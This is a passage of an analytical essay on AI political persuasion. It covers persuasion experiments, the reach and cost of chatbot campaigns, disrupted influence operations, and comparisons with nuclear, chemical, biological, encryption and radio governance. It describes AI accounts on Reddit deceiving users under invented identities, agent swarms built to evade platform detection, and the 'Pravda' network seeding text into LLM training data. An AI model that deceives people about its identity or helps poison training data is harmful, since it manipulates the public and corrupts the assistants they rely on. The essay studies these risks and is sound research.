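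If AI's lead comes from speed, it should shrink in spoken conversation, where the speed gap is smaller. The debaters typed about 34 words a minute, partly because the researchers had disabled pasting and did not let them type while they waited for a reply. People speak several times faster. An AI on the telephone would need about two minutes to say the 294 words it can write in a second. Face to face, a person can also use rapport and reputation. However, Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text for political messages, so a voice and a face may not help canvassers much.

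The comparison also depends on which people the AI was up against. Competitive debaters train to impress judges, and the canvassers usually work in person. Experienced salespeople or politicians might do better, and so might a friend or family doctor, whom the listener already trusts, unlike the strangers in these experiments. The participants were also paid volunteers who had agreed to talk, and people who would never sign up for such a study may be harder to persuade.

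Linch rates current AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion as a whole. This is compatible with the experiments because Linch is rating a much broader skill, which includes building relationships, holding the public's attention and even founding ideologies. An AI could win a 14-minute argument about rail fares and still be very bad at all of these.

Laboratory tests could also understate what AI can do, because researchers have to follow ethical rules that a fraudster would ignore. Researchers in Zurich departed from those rules when they secretly let AI accounts argue on a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to change their minds. According to Linch, the accounts did better than about 98% of the forum's human users. When OpenAI paid people to rate arguments that GPT-4o had written in the style of the same forum, the model did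 better than only about 78%. The Zurich accounts used invented identities to suit their arguments, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. The people they persuaded had asked to hear the other side, which most voters never do, but had not agreed to be in an experiment and did not know they were talking to a machine.

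## Whether the effects reach whole populations

An AI campaign could persuade everyone who talks to it and still leave public opinion where it was, because most people would never talk to it. To change a society, it would need many people to start a conversation and stay long enough to hear the arguments. The effect could still be lost if they later heard an equally good case from the other side or drifted back to their old opinion. Experiments with paid volunteers mostly don't test whether these conditions hold.

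### The reach calculation

A simple formula gives a rough estimate of the effect on a whole population:

average shift = share of people reached × shift per person reached × fraction of the shift that lasts

Suppose 2% of a country's adults complete a persuasive conversation with an AI. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 within months. The shift in the country's average opinion would therefore be about 0.26 points (0.02 × 12.9) straight after the conversations and about 0.04 points (0.02 × 1.9) months later.

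Suppose half the country uses an assistant whose slanted answers move each user by only half a point. The national average then moves by 0.25 points, almost exactly as much as the persuasive campaign moved it at its peak. People also go back to their assistant every week, which could renew the effect as it fades.

The half-point figure is invented, and the eight-week test by Velez and colleagues suggests the true figure could be close to zero. The formula also doesn't account for the chance that people who change their minds will persuade their friends, or that two campaigns with equally good chatbots will cancel each other out. An average also doesn't show where the shift happens, which matters a great deal if most of it is among undecided voters in a close district.

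The share of people reached usually matters most because it varies so much. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research showing that digital content varies far more in how many people see it than in how persuasive it is. A very good message might be twice as persuasive as a mediocre one, but it could easily have a thousand times the audience.

Few products have ever had an audience as large as the main assistants have. OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users are roughly one person in seven worldwide. Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October 2026, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says*. These figures can't be added together, because they cover different periods and many people use both products. Most users want help with something other than politics. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing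 too fast* (October 2026) reports that, before the 2026 midterm elections, 21% of American adults said they had used AI, or planned to, to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. If the assistant in the illustration influenced only that 21%, it would have to move each of them by about 1.2 points to have the same effect on the average.

These numbers count against the view that AI is a weapon. If a foreign army gets 2% of a country's people to talk with its AI, even shifts as large as those in the experiments barely change average opinion. People who see AI as one more information technology can take this as support. But the supplier's assistant in the illustration reaches 25 times as many people as the army's campaign, so it could change average opinion by the same amount with a twenty-fifth of the effect on each person.

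### What it costs to persuade one voter

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* follows the political scientist John Zaller in dividing persuasion into two steps. A voter first has to receive a message and can then accept or reject it. In experiments with more than 10,000 people, chatbots built on two older versions of Claude were no better at getting people to accept a message than a video of a teacher or real campaign advertisements. Any cost advantage the chatbots had therefore had to come from getting voters to receive the message.

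To get people to talk to a chatbot, the researchers ran ads on Meta's platforms, ran more ads that offered $1 for a conversation, and recruited paid participants on Prolific. They assumed that one conversation in twenty would win a vote, the rate their experiment found a month after the conversation.

| Recruitment | Cost per conversation | Cost per vote |
|---|---|---|
| Meta ad, no payment | $3.68 | $74 |
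| Meta ad offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |

Recruiting through Prolific is the cheapest method but the hardest to expand, because Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States. A campaign that talked to all of them would gain about 5,500 votes. The Meta ads could reach far more people, but of the 8,253 who saw the offer of $1, only 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. If the same ad reached 130 million American adults, it would produce about 1.1 million such conversations and 57,000 votes, equal to 0.04% of the people who saw it.

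The researchers compared these costs with $100 per vote for conventional advertising. That figure assumes that an ad on YouTube, where nobody pays viewers to concentrate, keeps only 1% of the effect it has in a survey experiment. This was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they asked, and the median was 14%. They chose the lowest because field studies often find almost no effect and experts tend to overestimate persuasion. Yet they assumed that the chatbot would keep 100% of its effect outside the laboratory, even though people recruited on Prolific were more willing to engage with it than people recruited on Meta. At the median estimate, a vote won by advertising would cost about $7, much less than any of the chatbot figures.

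It is therefore unclear whether chatbots are cheaper. The models that beat the debaters and canvassers are newer and probably more persuasive, which would lower the cost. But a chatbot twice as persuasive would still cost at least $24 per vote at these recruitment prices, and it would not reach more people.

### Campaigns that text with voters

American campaigns have started using AI in text messages, which let them start conversations without buying an ad for each one. A person usually writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over if the voter replies, as Javaid (2026) reports in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*. Convos, one of the companies selling this service, worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and had reached about half of its target of 100 campaigns by July 2026. Its co-founder Andrew Missey told Campaigns & Elections in *A Startup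 Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* that open-ended conversations would work better than the usual block of text with a link.

Another company, Vector Political, told Javaid that it had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and held between 20,000 and 30,000 conversations. It said that 5–10% of people reply, and that 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts. These rates imply that between 0.5% and 2% of the people contacted exchange that many, so the 2% in the illustration is at the top of that range. The company also has a commercial interest in reporting high figures, because it sells the service.

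The best-documented case is Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026. A group called Defend Our Courts used Convos's assistant to support the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, among voters it had identified as undecided. It texted more than 1.1 million people and over 10,000 replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). That is about 0.9%, and some of them presumably replied to ask for the texts to stop. Even if everyone who replied had moved by the full 12.9 points, the average shift among the people texted would have been about 0.12 points. Taylor won by a wide margin, but the published figures count only texts and replies, which isn't enough to determine whether the assistant won her any votes.

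Campaigns may benefit even if the conversations change nobody's mind. The bots record what each voter cares about, and campaigns use the answers to shape later messages. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political said, "We're listening at a scale that campaigns have never listened at before."

Political texts could also become less effective. Jessica Alter, who chairs a nonprofit that helps Democrats with digital marketing, told Javaid that the texts worked until campaigns overused them. One voter in Cleveland described getting up to five a day and not knowing who sent them. If AI makes it cheaper to handle replies, campaigns will probably send more texts, and people may answer fewer of them. An individual campaign can gain from sending more for a while, but campaigns as a whole might reach no more people than before.

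### AI-made advertising in the 2026 midterms

Many more Americans saw political ads made with AI than talked to a campaign's chatbot. By one count, campaigns and other groups spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, according to Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (November 2026). That is over 3,000 times as much as in 2024, mainly because spending that year was only roughly $60,000. About 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups.

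Some of the ads used AI for images that a campaign would otherwise have bought from a stock library, while others showed opponents saying things they never said. In Texas, Attorney General Ken Paxton paid for a 40-second clip in which Senator John Cornyn, his rival for the Republican nomination, danced with the Democrat Jasmine Crockett. Deseret News (2026) calls the clip obviously fabricated. The Texas Tribune (2026) found candidates using AI to mock opponents and dramatise attacks, as cartoonists and ad makers did long before AI.

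Spending on promotion shows how much a campaign paid to put its ads in front of people, not how many votes the ads changed. A video made with AI can't hold a conversation, so there is little reason to expect it to have more effect than an ordinary political ad. AI makes an ad cheaper to produce, but the campaign still has to pay for the airtime. A convincing deepfake could do more damage than a video of a senator dancing, particularly if it appeared the night before an election, but the $187 million total includes both kinds.

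### What covert operations have achieved

Governments and firms that run covert influence operations have used AI for several years, and OpenAI regularly publishes what it finds when it bans their accounts. It rates each operation on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far the content spreads beyond the accounts that posted it.

Many influence operations have produced a lot of content that reached almost nobody. In one, nicknamed "Nine emdash Line", the operators generated large numbers of comments for several platforms. Most posts got little or no response, and often the only replies came from the operators' other accounts, so OpenAI rated the operation Category 2. It gave a lower rating, Category 1, to a campaign from China that falsely claimed hackers had stolen ChatGPT users' data. Another Chinese campaign tried to exploit Americans' worries about data centers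 and energy prices, but OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) found no evidence that it had spread meaningfully beyond its own activity.

View counts can also be misleading. An operation called "Stop News" posted videos with an AI newsreader, and the 50 videos on its YouTube channel got about 255,000 views. But OpenAI found no sign that anyone had shared the videos or cited them in the media, and the operation's main X account had 172 followers.

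The two operations in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) did much better. The first, which OpenAI called "Dark Clark", worked from Russia and tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. Its operators claimed to have posed as education officials in Lima in May 2026 and emailed schools, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera led a nationalist movement that sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. At least one school appears to have held such an event, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Newspapers in Peru and Poland ran stories, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban on Bandera's supporters.

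OpenAI rated the operation Category 5, the highest rating it had given any operation it disrupted, but AI seems to have contributed little to the operation's success. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them using it to create campaign material. They did use it for some forged leaks and audio scripts, and a few of the claims in these spread far enough to prompt official denials, according to Antoniuk (2026) in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. They also ran a research centre under a false name and paid real researchers in Latin America, who apparently did not know whom they were working for. The centre published more than 60 articles, many of them original research, according to Lautman (2026) in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's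 Network*.

AI was more useful to the second operation, which came from Iran. The operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and write to editors. About a dozen outlets, one with almost 2 million Facebook followers, published or republished nearly 100 of the articles. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that an Iranian operation would have struggled much more with this a few years ago. The operators also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments. OpenAI rated the articles Category 4 and the comments Category 2, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

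The same people in the Iranian operation used the same tool for both, but the articles spread further because they appeared in outlets that already had readers. OpenAI sees the same pattern in the 30 covert operations it has exposed over two and a half years. Those that got stories into real media tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. AI can help place stories by removing the clumsy English that used to put editors off, but an editor still has to accept the article.

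None of these ratings measures belief. The Russian hoax did not have to change the mind of a Polish politician who already despised Bandera, and nobody surveyed the readers of the Iranian articles. The operators' own reports are unreliable because the operators claimed credit for events they had nothing to do with. OpenAI can also see only the operations that use its models and that it catches. A more careful group running an open-weight model on its own computers would not appear in the record, so the record probably overrepresents careless operators.

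### Swarms that fake a consensus

Fake accounts could also influence people who never talk to them, by making an opinion look popular. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, January 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn that "swarms" of AI agents would do this far better than earlier bots. The paper's 22 authors include Bostrom and the Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa.

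The agents in a swarm keep stable identities and remember past conversations. They work towards a shared goal but vary what they say, adapt to people's reactions in real time and operate across platforms with little human supervision. Older bots posted near-identical messages on a schedule, and platforms caught them by looking for accounts that behaved alike. A swarm could avoid being caught this way by giving each persona its own slang, photograph and posting habits.

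Swarms may matter because people judge an opinion partly by how many others hold it. This works well when those others made up their minds separately, and the average of many independent guesses often beats an expert's. But one operator could place thousands of personas in communities with different politics, where they would praise the same idea in each community's own language and like each other's posts. A conservative and a socialist might then each conclude that people on all sides had come to support the idea. They would be counting one operator's view thousands of times, and if they repeated the idea to their friends, the consensus would become partly real.

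A swarm of AI accounts could reach a larger share of people, because everyone who scrolls past the conversation counts as reached. How much it would shift each person's views is unknown. Schroeder and colleagues cite laboratory evidence that AI can change firmly held beliefs, and deepfakes in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. The secret Reddit experiment did not test whether a crowd of fake people can make an opinion seem normal, because its AI accounts argued with people one at a time.

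The best evidence against the argument comes from 2016, when Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a large operation on Twitter with human staff. Only 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, and that human staff are slow and expensive in ways that AI is not. This is only a partial answer, because much of the extra content that cheaper staff could have posted might have gone to the same 1%. To reach other users, a swarm would have to enter communities that weren't looking for it, and it is not yet clear that AI can do this at scale. The failures in OpenAI's reports don't show that it can't, because the personas in "Nine emdash Line" were crude and obviously coordinated.

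Schroeder and colleagues call the harms conditional. They expect some people to move to smaller groups or rely more on established news outlets, which would limit what a swarm could do. Platforms have mixed incentives. Fake accounts inflate the activity figures that bring in revenue, but users may leave if they can no longer find real people.

Some of the harms don't require anyone to change their mind. A swarm could send a journalist or a local politician thousands of tailored insults until they withdrew from public life. It could also make people suspect that any stranger online is a bot, and an operator who wants this effect might want the swarm to be discovered. That suspicion is close to the breakdown of public conversation that Harari fears.

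A swarm could also write text for language models to train on. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network publishes copies of the same articles on hundreds of websites that are awkward to read and get few visitors. Schroeder and colleagues think the articles are mainly meant for the software that collects training text. If models learn from them, an operation with almost no readers could reach hundreds of millions of people through AI assistants. The websites are evidence of what the operators want, but they don't show how much of the material ends up in the assistants' answers. NPR's test suggests that chatbots reject most, but not all, such stories.

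### The experiment that would settle the question

Defend Our Courts could have answered much of the question in Wisconsin if it had left some voters out at random. A better experiment would randomly divide a state's voting precincts into three groups before an election. Voters in the first group would get texts from an AI that can hold a conversation, those in the second would get texts from human volunteers, and those in the third would get none. The second group is necessary because a campaign could send human texts anyway, so the experiment should measure how much more effect the AI texts have.

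Researchers would compare all the voters in each group, including those who deleted the text unread, so that low reach would reduce the measured effect as it would in a real campaign. The rival campaign would continue as usual and provide the opposing arguments. Researchers would use official results to measure the effect on votes, and surveys several months later to check whether any change in opinion had lasted.

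To reliably detect an average shift of 0.26 points with a simple survey, researchers would need roughly 200,000 people in each group, assuming answers have a standard deviation of 30 points. Few research budgets could cover that. Researchers could instead compare precinct vote counts, which cost nothing extra and include everyone who voted. Because precincts differ for many other reasons, they would need many precincts and would have to adjust for past results. Real campaigns seem to be big enough for such an experiment, given that 1.1 million people were texted in Wisconsin.

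This would not test the influence of an assistant that people choose to use. Secretly slanting that assistant's answers during an election would test it fairly, but would be indefensible. Researchers could instead use existing differences between assistants, such as Grok and ChatGPT. They could randomly assign volunteers to use one of the two, or no assistant, for a year that includes an election, and then compare their views and votes. They would also have to record what else the volunteers read and watched, because a slanted assistant might replace an even more slanted television channel.

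## Comparisons with nuclear weapons and other dual-use technologies

Nobody has run such an experiment, so governments have to decide what to do about AI's influence without knowing how large it is. Many people reason from older technologies instead, most often nuclear technology. Like AI, it is dual-use, with both peaceful and harmful uses. It is also an encouraging example, because only nine countries have nuclear weapons more than 80 years after the first nuclear explosion.

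### What researchers take from nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Some study the 1930s and 1940s to learn what people can do about a dangerous technology before it arrives. The physicist Leó Szilárd, for instance, urged his colleagues to keep their research on nuclear fission secret, with limited success. Soviet spies later got past the security of the Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear bombs.

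Other works borrow from Cold War strategy. Nuclear powers avoid attacking each other partly because neither side would survive. A proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction applies similar reasoning to AI: a country would hold back from trying to dominate the world with AI because its rivals could attack the infrastructure it needed. Many works discuss international bodies, especially whether AI needs an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Newer works look at how countries regulate nuclear power at home. Plant operators have to show that certain risks stay below a set level, and some researchers want AI developers to do the same.

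Hatz concludes that the nuclear comparison can help even where the technologies differ, because it supplies bold options, warnings about what fails, and concepts such as deterrence. The Baruch Plan is both a bold option and a warning. After the Second World War, the United States proposed that countries hand over all dangerous nuclear work to an international organisation. The Soviet Union rejected this as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and a plan for AI that locks in one country's lead would probably be rejected too. But the plan showed that governments could seriously discuss giving up control of their most powerful weapon, which makes equally drastic proposals for AI easier to raise.

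This is a fair defence of nuclear history as a source of ideas. But Hatz included only works that make recommendations about AI, so she may have missed people who looked at that history and found nothing to recommend. She also sorted the works into four problem areas, none of which is influence on minds.

### Why AI is a poor match for the bomb

*The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) warned that comparing AI to nuclear weapons distorted the debate about regulation. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) argues in more detail that the comparison fails.

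One difference between AI and nuclear technology is how general AI is. Nuclear power provides less than 10% of the world's energy, and the most important use of nuclear technology in international politics is the bomb. AI has uses in almost every industry, and most of them have nothing to do with weapons.

Horowitz and Kahn, like Narayanan and Kapoor, argue that AI has no counterpart to enriched uranium that governments could withhold. They describe nuclear controls as essentially an export cartel, and a cartel works only if its members control something nobody else can get. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent, since one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates their production and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. But smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of chips into China, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number of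 chips a developer needs.

Horowitz and Kahn's last objection is that AI's effects are gradual. Even one crude nuclear bomb transforms a country's position in the world. AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine, because its value depends on how well it works rather than on whether a country has it. They accept that superintelligence could change this by giving its creator a lasting lead, but consider the idea unproven.

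The evidence on persuasion supports critics of the comparison with nuclear weapons. In experiments, larger models were only moderately more persuasive, and researchers could make a small, freely available model as persuasive as an older commercial one. These results show no sign of a threshold at which a model suddenly becomes a weapon against minds, and little sign that a few rich countries could keep persuasive models to themselves.

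Hatz disagrees with Horowitz and Kahn less than it seems. Horowitz and Kahn object to copying nuclear policy, while Hatz mostly defends borrowing ideas from nuclear history, including the idea that some nuclear policies won't work for AI. They still disagree about how much attention the comparison deserves. Horowitz and Kahn think working on an "IAEA for AI" takes time away from more practical rules. Hatz replies that researchers should examine the comparison because policymakers already use it.

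Some researchers still choose the nuclear comparison deliberately. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) applies it to military AI on the grounds that the dangers are of similar size, that rival superpowers have a long record of verifying nuclear agreements, and that people working on AI already understand ideas such as deterrence. These grounds are reasonable for autonomous weapons but apply much less well to influence, because nothing in the persuasion experiments resembles a danger of that size and inspectors can't count changed minds the way they count missiles.

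### Nuclear weapons and AI influence compared

Whether nuclear controls could work for influence depends on more specific features than "dual-use" or "dangerous":

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | AI influence |
|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | Yes, immediately | Seldom without a control group |
| Scarce input | Yes, plutonium or enriched uranium | No for the model, yes for an audience |
| Detectable use | Yes, almost anywhere | Often for public posts, seldom for private chats |
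| Separable civilian use | Largely | Not in the model, partly in what people do with it |
| Traceable attacker | Usually | Seldom for covert campaigns, usually for suppliers |
| Possible defence | Very little, apart from threatening to retaliate | Yes, if people know they need it |

After Hiroshima, nobody doubted what an atom bomb could do, and Horowitz and Kahn think nuclear controls depended on the worldwide agreement that followed. Influence usually does harm by slightly shifting what many people think, and any one of them may have changed their mind for other reasons. Cases that cause an outcry, such as Grok's praise of Hitler, tend to be clumsy and persuade few people.

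Building a persuasive model requires no material as rare as plutonium. Getting an audience is much harder, as the campaigns that texted voters found. A government can't physically secure people's attention as it can plutonium, but it can easily find out which companies have most of it.

Instruments around the world can detect a nuclear explosion. Researchers can also find fake posts, at least in principle, because they must be public to work. But only the user and the supplier see a slanted answer in a private chat with an AI, and the user may not recognise it as slanted.

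Klyman and Piliero (*AI and the A-bomb*, 2024) emphasise that a country can run nuclear power stations without ever making material for a bomb. The United States has nuclear energy agreements with nearly 50 countries that rely on this separation between civilian and military uses. The separation is less sharp than they suggest, since centrifuges that enrich uranium for reactors can go on to enrich it for bombs, but inspectors at least know what to measure. An AI model contains no similar separation between harmless and harmful uses, as Narayanan and Kapoor's example of marketing and phishing emails shows.

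Early-warning systems can usually show where a missile came from, but influence is harder to trace. Baade (2018) notes in *Fake News and International Law* that people can plant information online without leaving significant traces of its origin. Even when a state's connection is open, as with the Russian government's heavy funding of the news channel RT, the state may not be legally responsible. International law holds a state responsible for a company's conduct only if the state directed or controlled that conduct, and funding alone doesn't show that. Slanted answers from an AI assistant are much easier to trace, because everyone knows which company runs the assistant, but proving that the company intended the slant is harder.

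No country can reliably stop a large nuclear attack, so nuclear powers threaten to retaliate. People can often resist influence, however, by ignoring it, checking it or listening to the other side, and most of its measured effect disappears within months. A foreign influence campaign also leaves a country's cities intact, so a country that discovers one can respond by publishing what it knows. These defences fail only when people don't notice that anyone is influencing them.

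Nuclear weapons are both more dangerous than AI influence and easier to control, partly for the same reasons. A bomb's effects are so obvious that governments wanted controls, and its ingredients are rare enough for the controls to work. Applying the nuclear model to AI influence carries over the alarm, but AI influence has no scarce ingredient like uranium for governments to restrict.

Deterrence, one of the concepts Hatz considers useful, is also much less effective against AI manipulation, because a government can't credibly threaten to punish an attack it may not notice or an attacker it may not be able to identify. The warning from the Baruch Plan applies more directly. China would be unlikely to accept a system in which the United States and its companies decided what counts as manipulation, and the United States would be unlikely to let China decide.

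### Chemicals that act on the brain

Some chemicals act directly on the mind, so the rules for them might seem a closer match for AI. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons but allows toxic chemicals for certain purposes, including law enforcement, which is why police can use tear gas. For years, it was unclear whether this exception also let police spray chemicals that act on the central nervous system, such as powerful sedatives.

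In December 2021 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention decided that law enforcement could not use aerosolised chemicals that act on the central nervous system. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the convention, published the decision as *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021). Tear gas mostly causes temporary irritation, but these chemicals do more than irritate. They can have a very low safety margin as a spray, because the spray spreads unevenly, people react differently and the drug has to work fast. Their use in law enforcement had already caused deaths and permanent harm.

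The OPCW (2021) announced that the decision had 52 sponsors. It passed by 85 votes to 10, with Russia voting against it. According to the Russian news agency TASS (2021), Russian envoy Alexander Shulgin complained that the decision did not name the chemicals it was meant to ban. He said there were about 10,000 such substances, with uses in agriculture, medicine and other fields.

People make the same objection to rules on AI persuasion, since a tutor and a manipulator can use the same model. But the convention treats any toxic chemical, listed or not, as a weapon unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose and has it in a type and quantity that fits that purpose. A hospital can keep an anaesthetic for surgery, but an army that puts the same anaesthetic in a grenade has made a chemical weapon. The 2021 decision likewise forbids one way of using these chemicals on people without restricting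 their other permitted uses.

States can write a rule against a harmful use of something that also has thousands of harmless uses. It is less certain that they will obey it, particularly as Russia rejected the rule on these chemicals. The members also asked their scientific advisers to keep reviewing new research on the chemicals and report back. A rule about AI would need similar reviews, because AI changes much faster than chemistry.

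The comparison fails partly because persuasion is so common. Few people have an honest reason to spray a sedative into a crowd, so a ban restricts almost no legitimate activity. But people try to persuade each other all day, and a ban on persuasion by AI would also restrict charities, teachers and doctors unless it distinguished fair methods from unfair ones. A drug also works on anyone who breathes in enough of it, whatever they believe, and a laboratory can detect it in their blood. In the experiments, AI persuaded people mostly by giving them reasons, which they were free to reject.

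### The "brain-control weaponry" listing

Later that month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2021) put China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences and eleven of its research institutes on a list of foreign organisations that threaten American interests. The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, said that they used biotechnology to support the Chinese military, "to include purported brain-control weaponry". Anyone who wants to send them goods covered by American export rules needs a licence, which officials refuse by default.

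The rule does not define brain-control weaponry, and the department did not elaborate, according to Janes' *US blacklists more Chinese entities*. In a Financial Times report summarised by the Indian research group CCAS, an American official said more broadly that China was trying to develop military uses of gene editing, enhanced human performance and brain-machine interfaces, which connect a brain to a computer. The listed institutes work on subjects such as toxicology, radiation medicine and blood transfusion.

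None of this involves chatbots, so the listing doesn't show that the United States treats AI persuasion as a weapon. The word "purported" also suggests some doubt about whether the weapons existed or worked. The listing works as a control only if the institutes need American goods. That can be true of laboratory equipment, but a propagandist with a downloaded model doesn't need to import anything.

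### Dual-use biology

Research on dangerous microbes, like AI research, can be used to help or to harm. Learning how a virus becomes more infectious may help scientists prevent an epidemic, or may help someone start one. The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons, but it has no global agency to inspect laboratories or enforce the ban.

Klyman and Piliero nevertheless think biology offers a workable model. Some countries require scientists to assess the risks before they make a pathogen more dangerous, and governments could require companies to do the same before they release an advanced AI system. Klyman and Piliero also suggest sorting AI laboratories into levels of concern, and giving one agency the power to authorise them and another the power to shut them down.

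AI resembles biological research in two important ways. Regulators can examine an experiment or a model before it leaves the laboratory, even if they can't predict everything people will do with it. Once a developer releases an open-weight model, nobody can recall all the copies, just as nobody can recall an escaped virus.

Testing before release is the part of biosafety that applies best to AI influence. Containment applies much less well, at least until a model can do something far more dangerous than win an argument. Biologists can usually say what a safe laboratory looks like, and they don't plan to release a dangerous virus, whereas AI companies build models for people to use. If a test showed that a model was unusually persuasive, keeping it in the laboratory would also deprive people of a good tutor. A virus also spreads by itself and makes people ill whatever they think of it, while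 a persuasive model needs someone to run it and someone else to listen.

### Encryption

Encryption is the most similar of these technologies to AI because both are software. Narayanan and Kapoor treat the abandoned American restrictions on exporting encryption as a warning.

The case shows what can go wrong when a government tries to control software that has both good and bad uses. People can copy a program at almost no cost, and foreign programmers can write their own version. Honest companies that obey the restrictions end up with worse products, and criminals have little reason to obey them. Open-weight models raise the same problems, so once a persuasive model is available for download, an export rule will mostly burden the people who comply with it.

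The argument from personal freedom against restricting encryption is weaker when applied to AI persuasion. Encryption protects its user from other people, so restricting it leaves people more exposed. Persuasion acts on somebody else, and restrictions on manipulation are meant to protect that person.

Encryption and AI also reach people differently. Someone who had a copy of an encryption program in the 1990s could keep using it whatever its author or the government did. Most people use AI as a service, which its supplier can change quickly, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o. The history of encryption is therefore a strong argument against trying to stop the spread of open-weight models, which can also be copied. It is a weak argument for leaving the largest assistants unregulated, because a regulator could have their suppliers change them without tracking down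 copies.

### Propaganda on the radio

Governments have tried once before to restrict by treaty a technology that could reach foreign populations directly. In September 1936, representatives of 28 countries signed a convention on the use of radio "in the Cause of Peace," drawn up by the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations. The League published the text in 1937.

Each government promised to stop stations on its territory from inciting war or acts that threatened another member's internal order or security. It also had to stop broadcasts that harmed international understanding through statements the broadcaster knew, or should have known, were false. If a false statement went out anyway, the government had to make sure the station corrected it as soon as possible. Stations also had to check their news about international relations, especially during a crisis. These duties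 covered private broadcasters too, through conditions in their charters and licences.

The last provision made a government responsible for stopping an offending broadcast simply because the station stood on its territory. A country that objected did not have to prove that the government had ordered the broadcast, which is the kind of link lawyers still struggle to prove. A treaty on AI could make countries responsible for suppliers in the same way. Klyman and Piliero note that the Outer Space Treaty already makes countries responsible for their companies' activities in space.

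The convention achieved almost nothing. In March 1938 the prime minister told the British Parliament that only six signatories had ratified it and two other countries had joined (Hansard, 1938). It came into force two days later. Germany, Italy and Japan never signed. The Soviet Union signed but did not ratify it before the war, and the United States declined to join because its constitution protects free speech so strongly. Critics complained at the time that the countries likely to join would not have broadcast such propaganda anyway. According to Baade, nobody ever applied the convention in practice.

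The Soviet Union finally ratified it in the early 1980s. By then the Soviet government was accusing Western stations such as Radio Free Europe of subversion and often jamming their signals, and Baade thinks it wanted a better legal position against them. It reserved the right to take any measures to protect its interests and refused to let a court settle a dispute without its consent. East Germany joined soon afterwards. Its officials had privately concluded that the country already complied in full and would not need to change any laws.

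Western members began to leave the treaty. Baade sees the departures of Australia, France and Britain as a reaction to the Soviet ratification. That may not be the whole explanation, since the United Nations record of the treaty shows that France cited a conflict with its new broadcasting law. The Netherlands also left, and had given notice more than two weeks before the Soviet ratification arrived. But the episode still shows how a censor can exploit a treaty against false news, because the Soviet government could present the jamming of foreign stations as a defence of peace.

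The convention also covered only false statements. Baade distinguishes these from distorted news, which selects and presents true facts so that people draw a false conclusion. In January 2016 a girl disappeared in Berlin for about 30 hours, and Russian media reported her relatives' claim that foreigners had abducted her. The Russian news agency Sputnik later reported the police denial accurately but presented the case as a sign that refugees had made German cities less safe. More than 700 people demonstrated outside the German chancellor's office. Data from the girl's phone showed she had been at a friend's home. Baade concludes that Sputnik and RT did not break the rule against false statements, and he thinks the law should tolerate distorted news because governments would abuse a power to ban it.

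A rule against false statements would cover some AI influence, since the most persuasive models in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues often made false claims. But it would miss the history summaries that Shu, Karell and colleagues tested, which were accurate and still changed readers' opinions. Banning distortion would cover more of them, but it would also give officials a reason to interfere with almost any answer they disliked.

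Radio is easier to supervise than AI in one respect, because a foreign government can record a broadcast and complain about it but can't read private chats. But a radio station that corrected a mistake could not know whether the people who had heard the mistake were still listening, while an AI supplier that keeps records of its chats could send the correction to exactly the users who had received the mistake.

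### Was control impossible, or only unwanted?

Dumbacher lists the agreements on each technology and shows that countries have done much more to control physical technologies than information technologies. Binding treaties cover nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, as well as civil aviation and activities in space. For the internet, United Nations expert groups have recommended non-binding limits and ways to build trust. Automation has transformed missiles and military command since the Second World War, but no international agreement restricts it.

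The pattern has exceptions. Dumbacher counts autonomous weapons as physical, but the agreement she lists for them is only a political declaration. Countries have coordinated their use of radio frequencies, an information technology, through the International Telecommunication Union, which dates from 1865. This cooperation is easier because stations broadcasting on the same frequency interfere with each other, so even rivals benefit from coordinating.

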